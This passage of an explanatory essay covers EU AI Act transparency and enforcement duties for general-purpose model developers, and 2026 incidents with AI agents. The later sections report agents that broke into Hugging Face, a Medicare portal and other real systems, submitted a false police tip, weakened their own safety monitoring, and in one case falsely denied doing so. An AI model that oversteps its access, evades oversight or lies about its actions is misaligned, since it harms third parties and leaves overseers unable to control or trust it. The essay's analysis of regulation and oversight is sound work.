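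The employer may not want to run this test, however. If the CV reaches 70 points in 6 of 20 runs with the parental leave and in 14 of 20 without it, the employer has produced evidence of its own discrimination. An employer that never runs the test can truthfully write that it doesn't know why the model gave 64 points. But where the grade was decisive, the GDPR applies, and the Court of Justice has ruled that complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain. An employer that can't explain a language model's grades therefore shouldn't let them determine who gets an interview.

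*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the law should ask for justifiable AI instead of explainable AI. In the hiring example, the employer could justify the rejection by showing that the job involves using route-planning software every day and that the CV mentions none since 2024. The applicant could dispute this more easily than a statement about activations. But a sound justification can hide a bad cause. The lack of software experience may be real and relevant even though the model deducted the points for parental leave. A justification is therefore safest when a recruiter has made the decision herself and has not simply adopted the model's stated reason.

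The model's stated reasons may also differ between groups of applicants. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring whether the reasons for some groups are shorter, more negative or less specific to the field. An auditor can measure this from the texts alone. If men with weak CVs receive concrete advice while women with weak CVs receive vague remarks, the women have less to contest, even if the grades are equally accurate.

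The employer could avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to prepare inputs for a readable formula, as the network that reads payslips does for the loan score. The model would fill in a form with the applicant's years in transport planning, the software used and the licences held, and copy the line of the CV that supports each entry so that the applicant could correct mistakes. The form would have to ask for facts, because an entry such as "quality of experience" would be another unexplained grade. The form would miss some things that a good recruiter might value, such as having organised the transport for a large festival as a volunteer.

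## What developers of general-purpose models must show authorities, and what they disclosed in 2026

The software company in the hiring example probably rents its language model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Under the AI Act, this is a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. The developer has its own duties, which already apply. It has to show how it built the model, what the model can do and, for the most powerful models, how it controls the risks and what happened when something went seriously wrong. It does not have to explain why the model gave the applicant 64 points.

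### Files, risk assessments and incident reports

Article 53 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to document a model's training, testing and evaluation results and give this file on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI sets the minimum content, which includes the number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimises for, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

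Article 51 presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, just above the threshold. Article 55 adds duties for such models, including testing them, reducing their risks and protecting them from theft.

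| What the developer must provide | Who receives it | What the recipient can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | How the developer built and tested the model |
| Information on abilities and limits | Companies that build on the model | What they can rely on it to do |
| Summary of the training content | The public | What kinds of material it learned from |
| Risk assessments and test results (systemic risk only) | AI Office | What harm the model could do and what the developer does about it |
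| Reports of serious incidents (systemic risk only) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | What went wrong and how the developer responded |

The rejected applicant would learn almost nothing from this. At best, the model's developer warns the software company that grades vary from run to run, and the company passes the warning to the employer.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail in three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55 until a harmonised standard exists. Those who don't follow it must show another adequate way of complying, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code.

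Under the safety chapter, a developer gives the AI Office an unredacted report on a model's risks by the time the model reaches the market. The developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. After a serious cyberattack, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

Incident reports under the code should also include a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them. This is the closest the rules come to requiring an explanation of particular outputs. But a developer could describe a wrongly connected test server at length and say little about why the model exploited the connection.

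### The same access as an employee

Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* shows that the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The wording on ai-act-law.eu allows access through programming interfaces or other technical means, "including source code".

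*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* describes this access much more broadly. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, which researchers must be able to do to read and edit a model's internal activity.

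The developer may also have to switch off logging of what the Commission does with the model. Otherwise, the developer could see which weaknesses the evaluators were testing for and prepare its answers.

Independent experts can carry out the evaluation. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contract they had with a model developer in the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but many of the people who know how to test the most powerful models learned by working with the companies that build them.

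In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. Only outside lawyers and experts whom the developer names in advance can see the unredacted file, so its own staff may not read everything, and the public has no right to see the file.

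### Enforcement since August

Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the duties have applied since August 2025. But the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

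The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores such a request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. Fines for breaching the Act can reach 3 percent of annual turnover.

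By then the AI Office had more urgent questions. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

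In October, the Commission announced requests to both companies. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists some of the Commission's questions: how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

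In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, but formal investigations could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model comes onto the market, and both companies' models were being tested. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach for this reason. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer could reply that it never planned a real-world test. If that argument succeeded, the rules would not apply to a model during testing, when it often has the fewest safeguards.

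It is also unclear which incidents developers must report. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. An agent that breaks into a server and copies a few unimportant files may cause none of these. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes events that could have caused harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

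OpenAI reported that breach to the AI Office but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, filed no formal report on two other incidents. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The other concerned RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest, so there is no agreed account of what happened to explain.

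### The Medicare portal

Much more is known about an incident in Australia, because the government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

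| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
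| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been informed | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach by searching the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The records were good enough to reconstruct what the agent had done weeks earlier, so traceability worked in that sense. But records can't be used to detect a breach until a person or program examines them.

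The delay after the discovery is harder to excuse. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and then wrote to an address for security tips from the public. The email described a vulnerability that "an OpenAI model identified", and the agency handled it like an ordinary tip. Under the European code, OpenAI would have had five days to send a first report on a serious cyberattack. But that report would have gone to the AI Office, and Article 55 doesn't require a developer to tell the organisation whose server its agent entered.

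OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said only that none was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he also criticised OpenAI's response.

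The records show the agent's task, its failed attempt elsewhere and what it did next. They make it plausible that the agent broke in to get data for its task. But another agent with the same task and the same failed attempt might have stopped, and the records don't show why this one treated a closed system as an obstacle to get around instead of reporting that the data weren't available.

### Anthropic's two reports

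Anthropic reported a clearer technical cause in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which examined four cases where Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the four cases between 30 July and 9 September. These do not include a separate case that UK government testers reported.

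The configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real. Anthropic judged that they discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. This judgement places some of the blame on the models and not only on the test setup, but it describes the behaviour without identifying its cause. The models may have treated the systems as simulated because they were told so, or training may have led them to put finishing a task above any doubts about the simulation. These two causes would call for different remedies.

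Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less dramatic behaviour, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

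In one of these cases, a Claude model submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website's operators marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports on the case. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was shorter than in Australia, but a false tip in a murder investigation can do damage within days.

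Cutting off internet access prevents further incidents of this kind in tests, even if no one knows why the models acted as they did. For an authority that wants to protect the public, this may be the most important measure. It does little for customers, who often buy an agent because it can use the internet.

### No satisfying explanation

On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

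The denial shows why records matter more than an agent's own account. OpenAI could tell the denial was false only because it had other evidence of what the agent had done. If the agent had succeeded in disabling all monitoring, OpenAI might have had nothing to check its answer against.

Over-persistence would mean that the agent removed the monitoring because it got in the way of the task. Engineers can test this by rerunning the task 200 times in a sealed environment, half the time with a monitor that slows the agent down and half the time with one that doesn't affect it. If the agent weakens the monitor in 30 of the 100 slowed runs and in only 1 of the others, over-persistence is a good explanation. If the numbers are 30 and 28, the agent has some other reason. Even the first result wouldn't explain the false denial, and an agent that recognises the test might behave differently in it.

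OpenAI's admission is more useful to a regulator than a confident explanation would have been. A company can nearly always find a harmless-sounding reason for what its agent did, and outsiders couldn't easily refute it. Because OpenAI left the question open, the AI Office at least knows what to ask about next. The admission also raises the harder question of whether a developer should keep using an agent when it can't explain the agent's attempts to weaken monitoring.

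### How much outsiders should see

In all these cases, the public knows mostly what the companies chose to publish, apart from the Australian documents and the RubyGems researchers' findings. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results.

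*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a November 2026 report by the outside assessment group METR, used Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. This access also let METR conclude that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

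But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers can see METR's conclusion but can't check how well the redacted evidence supports it.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy seems plausible on its face. If the evidence shows which uses of AI accelerate research most, competitors could copy them, and a faster race would leave everybody less time to make the models safe. Secrecy can also protect victims. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready, and publishing details before the agency had fixed the portal would have helped other attackers. Detailed accounts of how a company monitors its agents could also help people, and perhaps the agents, evade the monitoring.

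Giving regulators access also increases the risk of theft, because each additional place with access is another target. The Commission asks developers how they prevent the theft of their models, but reserves the right to demand the weights itself. The implementing regulation therefore requires outside experts to maintain security protocols, and Article 78 requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential.

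These are good arguments against publishing everything, but they are weak reasons to withhold it from an authority, and they don't justify giving the company the final decision on what to disclose. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice left that decision to an authority or a court. Anthropic gave METR the evidence but decided itself what the public would see. If the AI Office needs the same evidence to assess compliance, it could request it under Article 91 and form its own view.

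Once the victim has closed the security gap, developers seldom need to keep secret what an agent did, when it did it, when they noticed, or when they told the people affected. The Medicare timeline includes all of these facts without revealing how to repeat the attack. The Act doesn't require developers to publish such timelines regularly, but doing so would let outsiders see whether they are getting faster at noticing and reporting incidents.

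The AI Office may lack the staff to use its new powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That may be enough to test one model thoroughly. But the unit would need the developer's own tools to search billions of runs for another incident like the Medicare breach, and it would first have to check that those tools don't miss anything important.
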